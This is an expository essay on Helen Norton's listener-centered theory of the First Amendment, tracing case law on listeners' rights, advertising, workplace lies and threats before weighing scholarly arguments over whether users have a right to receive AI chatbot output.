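# Helen Norton's Listener-Centered First Amendment Theory and AI Speech

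## How US free speech law already treats listeners

Helen Norton holds the Ira C. Rothgerber, Jr. Chair in Constitutional Law at the University of Colorado and, since 2020, has also served as Deputy Solicitor General for Constitutional and Civil Rights in the Colorado attorney general's office. She argues that free speech law should sometimes put listeners' interests ahead of speakers'. Listeners' interests are what people gain from receiving speech: information and the ability to make their own choices and govern themselves. She has applied this view to both human speech and AI output, and it starts from rules that US courts already follow.

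### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends this limit to the states. The limit applies only to government, so a newspaper that refuses to print a reader's letter does not violate the First Amendment.

Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies to something, and protection is whether it prevents a particular law from restricting covered speech. Suppose a campaigner drives through a suburb at three in the morning, reading a political speech over a loudspeaker. The First Amendment plainly covers the speech, but the town can probably still enforce an ordinance against amplified noise at night, because the ordinance applies whatever the words are and leaves the campaigner other ways to reach voters.

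The level of scrutiny a court applies determines how hard it is for the government to defend a law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", a standard the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The Court regards laws that single out one viewpoint as even worse. It exempts only a few traditional categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, from automatic strict scrutiny.

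Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. The government's interest must be substantial but need not be compelling, and the law must fit that interest reasonably closely. Courts apply this test to rules that apply regardless of content, like the noise ordinance, and a version of it to advertising. Rational basis review is weaker still. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, a court asks only whether the regulation is a rational way to address the problem. The choice of test often decides the case, so the parties spend much of their effort arguing about which one applies.

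### The right to receive information

The text of the First Amendment mentions speech but not listening. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) was the first to hold that the amendment includes a right to receive speech. The case arose from a 1962 statute on unsealed foreign mail. Customs officials examined such mail from designated countries, and when they judged an item to be "communist political propaganda," the Post Office sent the addressee a notice with a reply card. It destroyed the item unless the addressee returned the card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, who published and distributed pamphlets, learned in 1963 that the Post Office was holding his copy of the *Peking Review*. He sued instead of returning the card.

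The Court struck the statute down. Lamont could have received his magazine by returning a card, but the justices thought even this requirement would deter people. A schoolteacher without tenure, or anyone whose job depended on a security clearance, might well hesitate to send the government a written request for something it had labeled propaganda.

The Court enforced a right that belonged to the addressee. Justice Brennan explained in a concurring opinion that this mattered because it was far from clear that the First Amendment protects propaganda prepared abroad for a foreign government. Lamont would have had to show that it does if he had relied on the senders' rights, but he had a claim of his own. Brennan wrote that a marketplace of ideas with sellers but no buyers would be "barren." On this reasoning, a listener can have a good constitutional claim even where the speaker's claim is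 in doubt.

Consumers used the same idea eleven years later in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council, Inc.* (1976). Virginia treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise prescription drug prices. The plaintiffs were a woman whose illnesses required daily medication and two organizations with many members who bought prescription drugs, and no pharmacist sued with them. They had reason to want the advertisements because the price of tetracycline, an antibiotic, ranged from $1.20 to $9.00 among shops in one part of the state.

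The Court held that when there is a willing speaker, protection extends "to the communication, to its source and to its recipients both." Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that customers could still get prices in person or by telephone. The majority replied that it knew of no principle that lets the government restrict speech because listeners could get the message some other way.

The right to hear depends on a "willing speaker." The plaintiffs won the right to hear from pharmacists who wanted to advertise, but gained no claim against a pharmacist who preferred to keep quiet. The Court had gone further for audiences in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it upheld rules that made broadcasters carry replies and opposing views. Blocher, in *Listening on Campus* (2025), quotes the Court's statement that the right of viewers and listeners, not that of broadcasters, "is paramount."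 But that decision relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and in 1974 the Court refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers. Blocher also quotes a complaint by Norton and her co-author Toni Massaro that courts increasingly favor speakers when their interests conflict with those of listeners. The cases firmly establish that listeners have rights against the government, but give much weaker support to the idea that listeners outrank speakers.

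### Advertising and the Central Hudson test

Listeners' interests have had the most influence on the law of commercial speech, meaning advertising and similar speech that proposes a transaction. In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), the Court said that the Constitution did not restrain the government from regulating purely commercial advertising. The Virginia case was the first explicit ruling to the contrary, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

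The U.S. Supreme Court reduced the pharmacist's message to one sentence: "I will sell you the X prescription drug at the Y price." It assumed that the pharmacist's interest in saying this was purely economic. But it said consumers' interest in hearing it might be keener than their interest in the day's political debate, especially if they were poor, sick or elderly, because these groups spent a large share of their income on medicine and were least able to shop around. The Court also saw a public interest in the message, since a market economy depends on many private decisions that should be well informed.

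Virginia feared that price competition would drive out the more careful pharmacists. The Court answered that the state could set professional standards directly but could not protect customers by keeping them ignorant of lawful prices. It added that Virginia could still regulate deceptive advertising, so that commercial information would flow "cleanly as well as freely."

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the test that courts still use. During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted electricity use. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, and the utility Central Hudson sued. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court asked four questions in order.

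1. *Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content?* If not, the government may ban it and the inquiry ends. Nobody called Central Hudson's advertisements false. New York's highest court had thought them worthless because the company was a monopoly and its customers had no choice of supplier. The justices disagreed: electricity competes with oil and gas for heating, and even a monopoly's customer has to decide how much to buy.
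2. *Is the government's interest substantial?* New York offered two interests, saving energy and keeping electricity rates fair. Both qualified.
3. *Does the restriction directly advance that interest?* The link to fair rates was too speculative. The link to saving energy was direct, since the company would hardly have fought the ban unless it expected advertising to raise sales.
4. *Is the restriction more extensive than necessary?* Here the ban failed. It covered every promotional advertisement, including any for heat pumps or for electric backup to solar heating, which might not have raised total energy use at all. Nor had the Commission shown that a milder rule would fail. The Court suggested one, a requirement that advertisements state the relative efficiency and expense of the service on offer.

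The fourth question is now less strict than it sounds. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court explained that the fit between means and end must be reasonable, but the government need not use the least restrictive means available. This keeps the test within intermediate scrutiny.

Consumers' need for accurate information explains both why the law protects truthful advertising and why it doesn't protect false advertising. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the First Amendment's concern for commercial speech rests on the "informational function of advertising", so government may suppress advertisements that do not accurately inform. For example, the state needs a good reason to hide a truthful price list, which helps buyers choose, but the First Amendment does not protect a false one, which leads them into choices they would not otherwise have made. Norton reads the doctrine this way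 in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018). So did four justices in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), who wrote that truthful advertising is protected to ensure that consumers receive accurate information.

But listeners' interests cannot be the whole explanation. Voters need accurate information at least as much as shoppers do, yet the government has far less power to punish false political claims. A footnote in the Virginia opinion gives the rest of the explanation, which concerns speakers. An advertiser knows his own product and can check his facts before he publishes, and because he needs advertising to make a profit, regulation is unlikely to silence him. A newspaper reporting on a fast-moving story has neither advantage. The state can therefore regulate the accuracy of advertisements without deterring much truthful speech. Anyone who wants to apply the advertising model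 to another field has to ask whether the same is true there.

### Professional advice, compelled disclosure and lies

Clients and patients depend on professionals who know more than they do. In her 2018 essay, Norton grouped professional advice with advertising as settings where governments sometimes restrict speech for the listener's sake. The law has since moved against that reading. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy, challenged a 2019 state law that barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint. The vote was 8 to 1, SCOTUSblog reported, and the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. Norton was among the lawyers listed for Colorado, which lost.

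Professionals' speech thus does not get less protection merely because they are licensed. Some rules that serve clients survive, including malpractice liability, partly because the patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Informed-consent laws also stand, since they attach to a separate physical procedure and usually require disclosure of only uncontroversial facts. But a state can no longer easily forbid professionals from expressing a point of view to clients on the ground that it is bad care.

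Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to state certain facts. Outside a few settings, courts strongly resist it because forcing people to say something changes the content of their speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had actually reached charity, even though the information was true and donors would have liked to know it.

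Advertising is the main exception. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information. It reasoned that because advertising is protected mainly for informing consumers, advertisers have little constitutional interest in leaving facts out. The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting rule as a lower level of scrutiny for certain commercial disclosures that are "factual and uncontroversial." But in 2018 the Court refused to apply the rule to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, that California required in licensed pregnancy clinics. Election campaigns are another exception. The Court has repeatedly upheld laws that make campaign contributors and speakers identify themselves,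 which Norton attributes to the value voters place on knowing a message's source.

The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and a federal statute made that claim a crime. Six justices voted to strike the statute down. Four rejected any general exception for false statements and applied a test close to strict scrutiny. The other two applied something nearer to intermediate scrutiny and thought a narrower statute might survive. Fraud, defamation and perjury remain punishable because those lies cause legally recognized harm, but the government cannot punish a statement simply because it is false and the speaker knows it.

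### Positive and negative theory

These rules rest on two kinds of theory about why the law should protect speech. Positive theories hold that it should do so because of the good speech does. Most of that good goes to listeners. In Norton's summary of the literature, speech helps people govern themselves, exposes them to ideas and knowledge, and informs their choices. One positive theory instead values speech as the speaker's self-expression. Negative theories hold that the law should protect speech, whether or not it has any value, because government cannot be trusted to control it. Norton argues that these theories are also mainly about listeners, since they are the people a censoring government would keep things from.

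The two theories can support the same result. The Virginia opinion made a positive argument, that drug prices are useful to patients, and a negative one, based on suspicion of a state that protects its citizens by keeping them uninformed. The theories differ on speech that harms its listeners. Under a positive theory centered on listeners, a deceptive message has little claim to protection, and a law against it may serve the same purpose as free speech. Under a negative theory, deception alone does not justify such a law, because officials still have to decide what counts as deceptive and may decide in the government's favor. The four justices in *Alvarez* raised this concern, warning that a power to punish false claims about medals could become a power to list the subjects on which false statements are crimes.

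## When Norton would put listeners first

Norton agrees that officials might abuse a power to punish deception, but she doesn't think this danger should decide every case. She extends the reasoning behind the rules on advertising and professional advice to other listeners who deal with someone better informed or more powerful.

### The conditions and the three tools

In *Powerful Speakers and Their Listeners*, Norton (2019) argues that the government may regulate speech that frustrates the listener's interests in autonomy, enlightenment and self-government if two conditions hold. First, the speech must lie outside public discourse, which is speech to the public on matters of common concern. An employer takes part in public discourse when writing a newspaper column against the minimum wage, but not when telling a cashier what the minimum wage is. Second, the speaker must have more information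 or more power than the listener. Either is enough, so a used-car dealer who has no power over a customer but knows far more about the car meets this condition.

Under Norton's theory, the government may act but doesn't have to. A deceived worker gains no First Amendment claim against her employer, because the amendment limits only the government. A legislature has to pass a law first, and the theory is then a reason for courts to uphold it.

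Norton describes three legal tools. The law can forbid the stronger party from lying, require it to disclose the truth, and bar coercion by private speakers or the government. These tools suit most of the conflicts she has in mind, in which speakers want to lie or keep secrets. They fit less well when speakers insist on addressing people who want to be left alone, a conflict she also mentions, because unwelcome speech need not contain a lie or a threat.

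Norton gives a practical and a moral reason for rules that put listeners first. The practical reason is that they improve the quality of communication where one side could otherwise mislead or bully the other. The moral reason is that they treat listeners "as ends in themselves" and not merely as means to speakers' ends, a distinction from Kant's ethics. A seller who lies about a car, for example, treats the buyer merely as a means, using the buyer's own judgment to get their money.

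The moral reason applies to more speech than Norton would regulate. A politician who lies to voters also uses them as means, yet she proposes no general ban on political lies. Her first condition therefore needs separate support, and the obvious candidate is the danger of letting officials police political debate. Her theory thus already includes distrust of government, which limits how far she can discount that distrust elsewhere.

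### Employers and workers

Norton had already applied this reasoning to employers in detail. In *Truth and Lies in the Workplace* (2016), she argues that employers have both kinds of advantage over workers. They control workers' livelihoods and know more about the terms of the job and the outlook for the industry. They also know more about employment law because they deal with it repeatedly and have more resources. She limits her proposal to checkable facts, such as pay, hours, hazards and legal rights.

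Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, points out in *Truth, Lies, and Power at Work* (2017) that government agencies can detect only a tiny fraction of violations, so most enforcement depends on workers who notice violations and complain. Workers who don't know their rights are unlikely to do either.

Suppose a warehouse worker puts in 50 hours a week and has a legal right to overtime pay. Her manager falsely tells her that she has no such right, or that she is an independent contractor and not an employee. Estlund mentions both lies, and under Norton's approach the government could forbid them. The manager's lie leads the worker to give up money that the employer keeps, whereas the government did not have to show that Xavier Alvarez's lie about his medal harmed anyone. The manager could still tell her that overtime laws are a mistake, since the U.S. Supreme Court recognized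 in 1941 that employers may express their opinions on labor policy to their workers.

If the manager says nothing and the worker never learns of her right, the government would need the second tool, disclosure. In 2011 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union organizing, ordered employers to post a notice of workers' rights under federal labor law, including the right to join or refuse to join a union. Two federal appeals courts rejected the rule. One held that the Board lacked the authority to issue it. The other, the D.C. Circuit, relied in 2013 on a free speech provision in the labor statute, which it interpreted using First Amendment cases about forced statements of belief. Estlund thinks this reasoning is absurd. The notice would have taken up 1.3 square feet of wall, and nobody would have thought it expressed the employer's own beliefs. The D.C. Circuit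 disavowed part of its reasoning a year later, and in 2015 a lower court upheld an almost identical notice for federal contractors.

The third tool applies if the worker knows her rights and the manager remarks that people who make a fuss about overtime don't last long there. She couldn't prove his remark false, but she may well hear a threat in it. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), the Supreme Court said that judges must consider workers' economic dependence on their employers, which makes workers quick to notice implications that "a more disinterested ear" might dismiss. The case is the clearest support in workplace law for Norton's claim that the meaning of speech, and the government's power over it, can depend on the relationship between speaker and listener.

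Estlund finds the other support "somewhat sparse." The Board once policed factual misstatements in union election campaigns, but it had stopped by 1982 without producing an authoritative First Amendment ruling. Workers are an obvious captive audience, yet when Estlund wrote, labor law let employers fire them for refusing to attend anti-union speeches. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some people's speech to strengthen the voices of others. Those cases concerned political spending, and Norton wants to protect listeners from deception, not to equalize voices. Still, they show that the Court has little sympathy for arguments based on unequal power.

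Economists also question whether the inequality exists. In a competitive labor market neither side sets the wage, and workers with scarce skills may have more bargaining power than employers. Estlund answers that most people cannot easily leave their only source of income, and that those who stay and complain risk losing it. This is persuasive about most workers, but a rule for all employers would also cover a small firm negotiating with a sought-after engineer. This objection is weaker against Norton's information argument, because even the engineer may not know employment law.

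Estlund nonetheless concludes that Norton makes a persuasive case for regulating employers' false statements of fact and requiring accurate ones. She also notices that, because unions rarely have economic power over workers, the theory would presumably protect their speech more than employers' speech on the same subject, a consequence some readers will dislike.

Workplace speech may also be part of public discourse. In 1940 the Supreme Court treated the facts of a labor dispute as a matter of public concern. In *Threats to Workplace Speech in a Time of Free Speech Crisis* (2025), Norton herself describes workplaces as sites of democratic engagement and worries about efforts to restrict the flow of ideas there. Her two positions are compatible if whether speech counts as public discourse depends on its audience as well as its subject. Overtime policy is a public question, but a manager who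 misstates one worker's entitlement is not addressing the public. A speech to the whole staff just before a union vote is harder to classify, because it may mix facts about their jobs with arguments about unions in general.

### Reproductive health care

Norton would also apply the approach when service providers speak to women seeking reproductive health care. A woman visiting a clinic for the first time usually knows less than the staff about treatments and the clinic's services. A state could use all three tools here by forbidding a clinic to claim falsely that it performs abortions, requiring it to state which services it provides, and barring its staff from coercing a patient's decision.

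The law is less favorable to this extension than to the workplace one. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on California's pregnancy clinics limited the second tool, and *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) weakened the analogy to professional speech that Norton relied on in 2019. A ban on false statements about a clinic's own services is easier to defend because it resembles ordinary consumer protection. A rule about what the staff may advise would conflict directly with *Chiles*.

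### Speech that frightens its target

Listeners in the workplace and the clinic want accurate speech, but the target of a threat wants the speech to stop and may also want to speak herself. In *Fear and Free Speech*, Norton (2025) argues that courts overlook the target's interest in speaking.

Norton's main example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which she helped represent the state. A musician known in the case as C.W. received hundreds of disturbing messages from Billy Counterman, a stranger who kept getting around her attempts to block him. She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. Threats of violence were already outside the First Amendment's protection, but lower courts disagreed about how to identify them. Colorado's courts asked whether the recipient would reasonably see the words as a serious threat, considering the wider exchange, the medium and any history between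 the two people. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must also prove that the speaker was reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his words would come across as threatening.

The Court relied on the familiar concern that people who fear punishment for a misunderstood joke or a political exaggeration may keep quiet, so the law should leave a margin for error. Norton accepts this concern as legitimate, even though neither Counterman nor the Court showed that Colorado's standard had silenced anyone. But threats also frighten people into silence, and the majority never weighed that harm. Unlike defamation cases, where courts balance speech against the victim's reputation, threats cases involve speech on both sides, so a court can't use a general preference for free speech to decide which side to favor.

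Norton's evidence that fear silences people is substantial. In one survey she cites, 37 percent of the female journalists who had experienced threats, harassment or attacks said they avoided certain stories. The usual advice to answer bad speech with more speech also fails here. Only 9 percent of surveyed stalking victims who tried to discourage their stalkers said it helped, and replying can make the stalking worse. But these figures describe harassment and stalking in general. They don't measure how many more people Colorado's standard would protect than the recklessness rule does, and the choice between the two rules depends on that difference.

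Norton argues that the First Amendment permits a legislature or state court to choose Colorado's standard, and that the Supreme Court was wrong to take that choice away. She does not claim that the amendment requires the standard. *The First Amendment of Fear*, Tebbe's (2025) response to her article, draws the same general lesson, that harassment can silence its victims and so both sides have speech interests.

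The ruling also leaves states some room to prosecute repeated contacts without relying on what was said. A state can, for example, prosecute a man who phones a woman every morning and hangs up. In 2025 Colorado's supreme court held that prosecutors need not prove recklessness when a stalking charge rests on repeated contacts and not on their content.

Norton emphasizes that a stalker's target cannot protect herself by leaving or answering back. This changes the theory in one respect, because a stalker need not know more than his target or hold formal power over her. Whether listeners can leave or answer back may also be the better test for the workplace, since it explains why dependence on a job matters.

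### Who decides which listeners are weak?

Under Norton's theory, a legislature decides, at least at first, which listeners need help, and it can misuse that power. A legislature that opposes abortion could describe doctors as the powerful speakers and require them to read patients a list of disputed risks. One that dislikes unions could find that organizers have an advantage over workers. Norton's limit to checkable facts would exclude some of these laws, but someone would still have to check the facts.

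*Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* (2022), Norton's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, addresses this problem. She agrees that the government often deserves distrust, but objects that courts assume this when they should investigate it. People learn whom to distrust from experience with others' motives and competence, and they may have more reason to distrust a powerful company than a particular government agency. She therefore thinks courts should look for specific warning signs, such as officials protecting themselves from criticism, intolerance of an unpopular idea, a poor grasp of the subject, or a law so broad that officials can pick their targets. Where such signs are missing, or where listeners cannot protect themselves, she thinks courts should give distrust of the government less weight.

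Norton finds some support for this even in *Alvarez*, where the government lost. All nine justices accepted laws against impersonating an official and against lying to the government, including lies that cost nobody money. She infers that the government may punish a lie that is intended or likely to change the listener's conduct to the liar's advantage. The manager's lie about overtime fits this description well. So do lies to voters about how to vote, which she also thinks the government may punish. Her theory therefore allows some narrow rules in election campaigns, despite its first condition.

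Norton's approach conflicts with *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a town's sign rules because they distinguished signs by content. The majority did not require a bad motive, reasoning that later officials might use such a law for censorship even if the legislators who passed it had meant no harm. Norton sides with the justices who thought this too sweeping, and she points out that unlimited distrust of government would rule out every regulation of speech. But most of her warning signs concern the officials now in office, and only a narrowly written law also restrains their successors. A ban on misstating a worker's legal rate of overtime pay would do so, unlike a ban on "misleading" workers.

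In *Suspicion, Deference, and the First Amendment* (2025), Norton argues that judges can have principled reasons either to defer to the government or to be suspicious of it, and that they decide better when they state those reasons. She isn't simply asking courts to trust the government more. The paper starts with *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), in which the Supreme Court accepted a legislature's judgment that advocating the government's overthrow was inherently dangerous, without explaining why it deferred.

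Her reply thus has courts check a legislature's choice of weak listeners. This safeguard is unpredictable, because two honest judges could apply her factors to the same clinic law and disagree about whether the legislature wanted to inform patients or to discourage abortion. A flat rule of strict scrutiny would produce fewer disagreements, but only by striking down many useful laws along with the bad ones.

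### Grimmelmann's alternative

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also puts listeners at the center but asks less of officials. His *Listeners' Choices* (2019) treats speech as a matching problem, like assigning medical students to hospitals. Speakers choose whom to address, listeners choose whom to hear, and the law often has to settle conflicts between these choices. He argues that First Amendment doctrine "consistently honors listeners' choices." When some people want to hear a speaker and others don't, the willing listeners prevail. When speakers compete for an audience, the audience's preference decides. His theory mostly sets aside the content of speech, so it seldom requires judging which statements are true or which listeners are weak.

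It may be too strong to say that First Amendment doctrine consistently protects listeners' choices about whom to hear. *Unchosen Listening* (2025) concludes that doctrine has only "occasionally" shielded those choices, and Norton and Massaro's complaint that courts increasingly favor speakers supports that conclusion. But Grimmelmann also defends listener choice as an ideal, arguing in *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025) that the best First Amendment rules for any type of online platform give listeners the most effective control over the speech they receive.

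The two theories agree about Counterman's messages, since C.W. showed that she didn't want them by blocking him. They differ over the warehouse, where the worker is willing to listen and her manager is willing to speak, so there is no mismatch between speaker and listener. Norton thinks the law should address the manager's lie itself. Grimmelmann recognizes part of the difficulty, because he says that not knowing what a speaker will say limits a listener's choice. A listener needs some reason to doubt one source before she can use her freedom to choose another.

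## Why listeners' interests support protecting AI output

The speakers discussed so far are people, but Norton has also asked whether the First Amendment could cover speech with no human speaker. If the law protects speech mainly for listeners' sake, the absence of a human speaker may matter less than it seems.

She made this argument with co-authors in two articles. In *Siri-ously?* (2016), Massaro and Norton considered computers whose communication might one day have no "locatable and accountable human creator." A year later, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski answered objections and looked for limits in *Siri-ously 2.0*. Both articles concern strong AI, hypothetical machines that can actually think.

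### The argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a new kind of speech doesn't fit the old legal analogies, courts turn to the reasons for protecting speech at all.
2. Most positive theories protect speech because it benefits listeners.
3. Negative theories rest on distrust of government, which applies whatever the source of the speech.
4. Speech by strong AI could bring listeners the same benefits, and officials could have the same bad motives for suppressing it.
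5. Existing doctrine does not require a human speaker. Corporations have free speech rights, for example.
6. Current theory and doctrine therefore give courts little reason to deny coverage to strong AI's speech just because no human is speaking.

The conclusion is about coverage, so a court could accept it and still uphold a particular law.

The first step comes from a Slate article by Massaro and her co-authors, which Low (2017) reposted as *Does Amazon's Alexa Have Free Speech Rights?* Their example for self-government was a news story written by AI. A voter who reads an accurate account of her city's budget learns the same facts whether a reporter or a machine wrote it. The marketplace theory supports protection in a similar way, since a machine can add to the ideas that people choose from. Listener autonomy does too, because a patient who asks a machine to compare two treatments still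 makes the choice herself, with more information.

The argument for protecting speech out of distrust of government depends even less on having a human speaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein describes draft Chinese rules from April 2023 that would have required AI companies to reflect "socialist core values" and forbidden negative statements about the nation's leaders. Such rules would keep criticism from readers even if no human had written it.

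The exception, as Norton acknowledges, is the theory that values speech as the speaker's self-expression, because a machine with no self has nothing to express. She and her co-authors reply that listeners have autonomy too, and that a sufficiently advanced machine might one day be enough like a person to count as a speaker in its own right. Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks self-expression is the main point of free speech. Ann Bartow, who reviewed the 2017 article for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, recalled the late scholar C. Edwin Baker. He argued that the First Amendment's central purpose is to promote human liberty, and on his view benefits to listeners cannot make up for the absence of a speaker.

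The second step also doesn't by itself establish the last, because many things inform people without being speech. A hiker can learn about the weather from clouds, but the First Amendment doesn't cover clouds. Massaro and her co-authors answered in Slate that AI differs from a meowing cat or a crashing wave because it uses words and because people often build it to communicate. This limit is sensible, but it makes protection depend partly on people's purpose in building the AI.

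### From strong AI to today's chatbots

Massaro and Norton called the result "possible, but not inevitable." The 2017 article added that strong AI might never exist and made no claim about the state of technology. Later accounts tend to omit these caveats. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), a preprint that re-examines both articles, summarizes them as arguing that AI-generated speech "is protected," although they claimed only that current law makes coverage hard to rule out.

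They also blamed free speech law rather than the machines for the strangeness of this result, and hoped it might lead people to rethink that law. A reader who finds the conclusion absurd can therefore accept most of the argument and treat it as a reason to change the law.

The widespread use of chatbots changes which parts of the argument matter. The Slate article classed Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as weak AI. Alexa gave a narrow range of answers that reflected its programmers' choices, so courts could treat those answers as the programmers' speech. The article predicted that this analogy would fail for strong AI, whose behavior would be too unpredictable to attribute to a programmer. People still disagree about whether today's chatbots think, but these chatbots have already weakened the analogy because their developers neither write nor foresee most individual answers.

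Focusing on listeners separates two questions that the articles treated together: whether a chatbot could have rights of its own, and whether its users have a right to its output. The first may well depend on whether the chatbot thinks, but the second does not, because a voter can learn from an accurate answer even if the machine understood none of it. The argument about users therefore applies now, even without strong AI.

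### Who would hold the right?

The AI, its developer and the user who receives the output could each have a claim, and a single dispute can involve more than one of these claims. In 2017 Arkansas police investigating a death wanted recordings from the suspect's Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs Alexa. Amazon asked a court to quash the warrant. It claimed Alexa's responses as its own protected speech and did not argue that Alexa had rights. The ABA Journal's *Alexa's responses to customers are protected by the First Amendment* reported that Amazon also relied on the right to receive information. The suspect then agreed to hand over the recordings, so the court never had to decide.

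An AI's own claim to First Amendment protection is the weakest under current law. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, by University of Houston law professor Peter Salib (2024), argues against it in detail. Salib credits Massaro and Norton with seeing, years before ChatGPT, that a machine's output might be nobody's speech but its own. But he notes that everything they say about the value of AI speakers is also true of Belgians, who contribute to democratic culture, seek the truth and have autonomy. Belgians in Belgium still have no First Amendment rights, because the Constitution generally protects only citizens and people within US jurisdiction. It doesn't protect animals either. In 1983 a federal appeals court said that a talking cat was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

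Extending rights to AI would also raise questions that no earlier extension did. Salib asks whether an identical copy of a model could refile a lawsuit that the first copy had lost, and how many votes a model with many copies would get if it could vote.

Massaro and Norton can reply that they called such rights possible, not established. But Salib's comparison shows a limit to their reasoning. A Belgian lecture's value to Americans is a reason to give Americans a right to hear it, but it doesn't follow that the Belgian has a right to give it. The example of corporations doesn't help much either, because the Supreme Court treated a corporation as an association of citizens in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Its rights therefore come from the people in it, as Massaro and Norton accept.

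Developers have a better claim. In 2014 a federal district court protected the Chinese company Baidu's search results, comparing a search engine to a newspaper that decides what to print. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about developers' choices of training data and guardrails. Salib, however, argues that a chatbot's answers are no more its developer's speech than a child's words are her parents', because developers build the system to say almost anything, including things they would reject. Companies also often disclaim the output. Google, for instance, has told users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views.

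Both sides may be right about different laws. If a state required companies to train their models to praise its governor, it would override the companies' choice, even though no single answer expresses their opinion. When a family sues over one harmful answer that nobody at the company chose or foresaw, the company is much less like a newspaper editor.

Users speak when they write a prompt, and again when they adopt the machine's text as their own, for example by putting it in a research paper. Salib accepts this but argues that when the output first appears, the user is its listener, not its speaker, because people usually ask a chatbot for something they haven't thought of.

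Norton's argument best supports this second form, and others have reached it through different arguments. In *Robotica* (2018), Ronald Collins and David Skover base protection entirely on whether "the receiver experiences robotic speech as meaningful and potentially useful or valuable." Their argument doesn't depend on strong AI. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* explains that their "robotic speech" includes ordinary Google results and GPS directions. This approach avoids hard questions about machine minds, but usefulness alone is a very broad test. It would be hard to say why it covers GPS directions and not the reading on a thermometer.

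Sunstein comes closer to existing doctrine. He argues that government may not discriminate by viewpoint even when it restricts AI, and he calls listeners' rights "crucial" to that conclusion. The Blog of the APA's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026) quotes his general rule that a restriction on a speaker without constitutional rights still needs adequate justification if willing listeners object. Speech that is unprotected when it comes from a human, such as bribery or false advertising, is also unprotected when it comes from AI. Sunstein leaves open whether AI itself has rights, and he describes people's right to receive material from AI as an unanswered question. His view is therefore better read as a proposal for courts than as a summary of their decisions.

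### Objections to the listener's claim

Giving the right to users avoids the problem of machine rights, but it assumes that AI output is speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that it isn't, because speech requires a human who intends to communicate. This is why a black armband worn to protest a war is speech while scraps of the same cloth on a factory floor are not. They say AI output fails this test because developers don't intend any particular answer and models intend nothing. Since the right to listen is a right to receive speech, it doesn't cover AI output, even when users find that output meaningful. In the same way, a city can remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds it profound.

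Their further argument, that protecting AI output would add nothing to the marketplace of ideas, is out of date. It depends on models being unable to make significant innovations or persuade anyone, and models now do both. Their point about intention still holds, because a machine could produce a useful new idea without meaning anything by it.

Under Norton's premises, a reader might value an unintended sentence as much as an intended one, but it doesn't follow that courts already recognize a right to receive it. Corliss Lamont wanted a magazine that people had written, and the consumers in the Virginia case won a right that depended on a willing speaker. Atkinson and colleagues report that no binding US decision has extended free speech protection to anything created without significant, intentional human involvement. Extending the right to receive information to cover chatbot output would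 therefore be a new step, even if the reasons behind the right support it.

The comparison with the rock is less persuasive. Someone who finds meaning in a rock supplies all of it herself, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how her state's primary election works can learn something she didn't know. The comparison with smoke detectors is harder to distinguish, since people build them to inform other people. One possible distinction rests on distrust of government, because officials have little to gain politically from controlling when an alarm sounds but a great deal to gain from controlling how chatbots describe an election.

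Atkinson and colleagues seem to share some of this concern. They accept that restricting AI output could affect what users later say, and they think rational basis review would be too weak because a government could easily invent a reason to curtail output. They therefore recommend a weak version of intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a court would still meaningfully review the law even if a user failed to show that AI output is speech.

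Salib raises a different objection. He is willing to treat AI output as speech and agrees that Americans have an interest in hearing it, but he thinks this interest is weak when the speaker has no rights. He cares about the question partly because laws against dangerous output, such as help with making a biological weapon, might fail strict scrutiny or survive only in a form too narrow to work.

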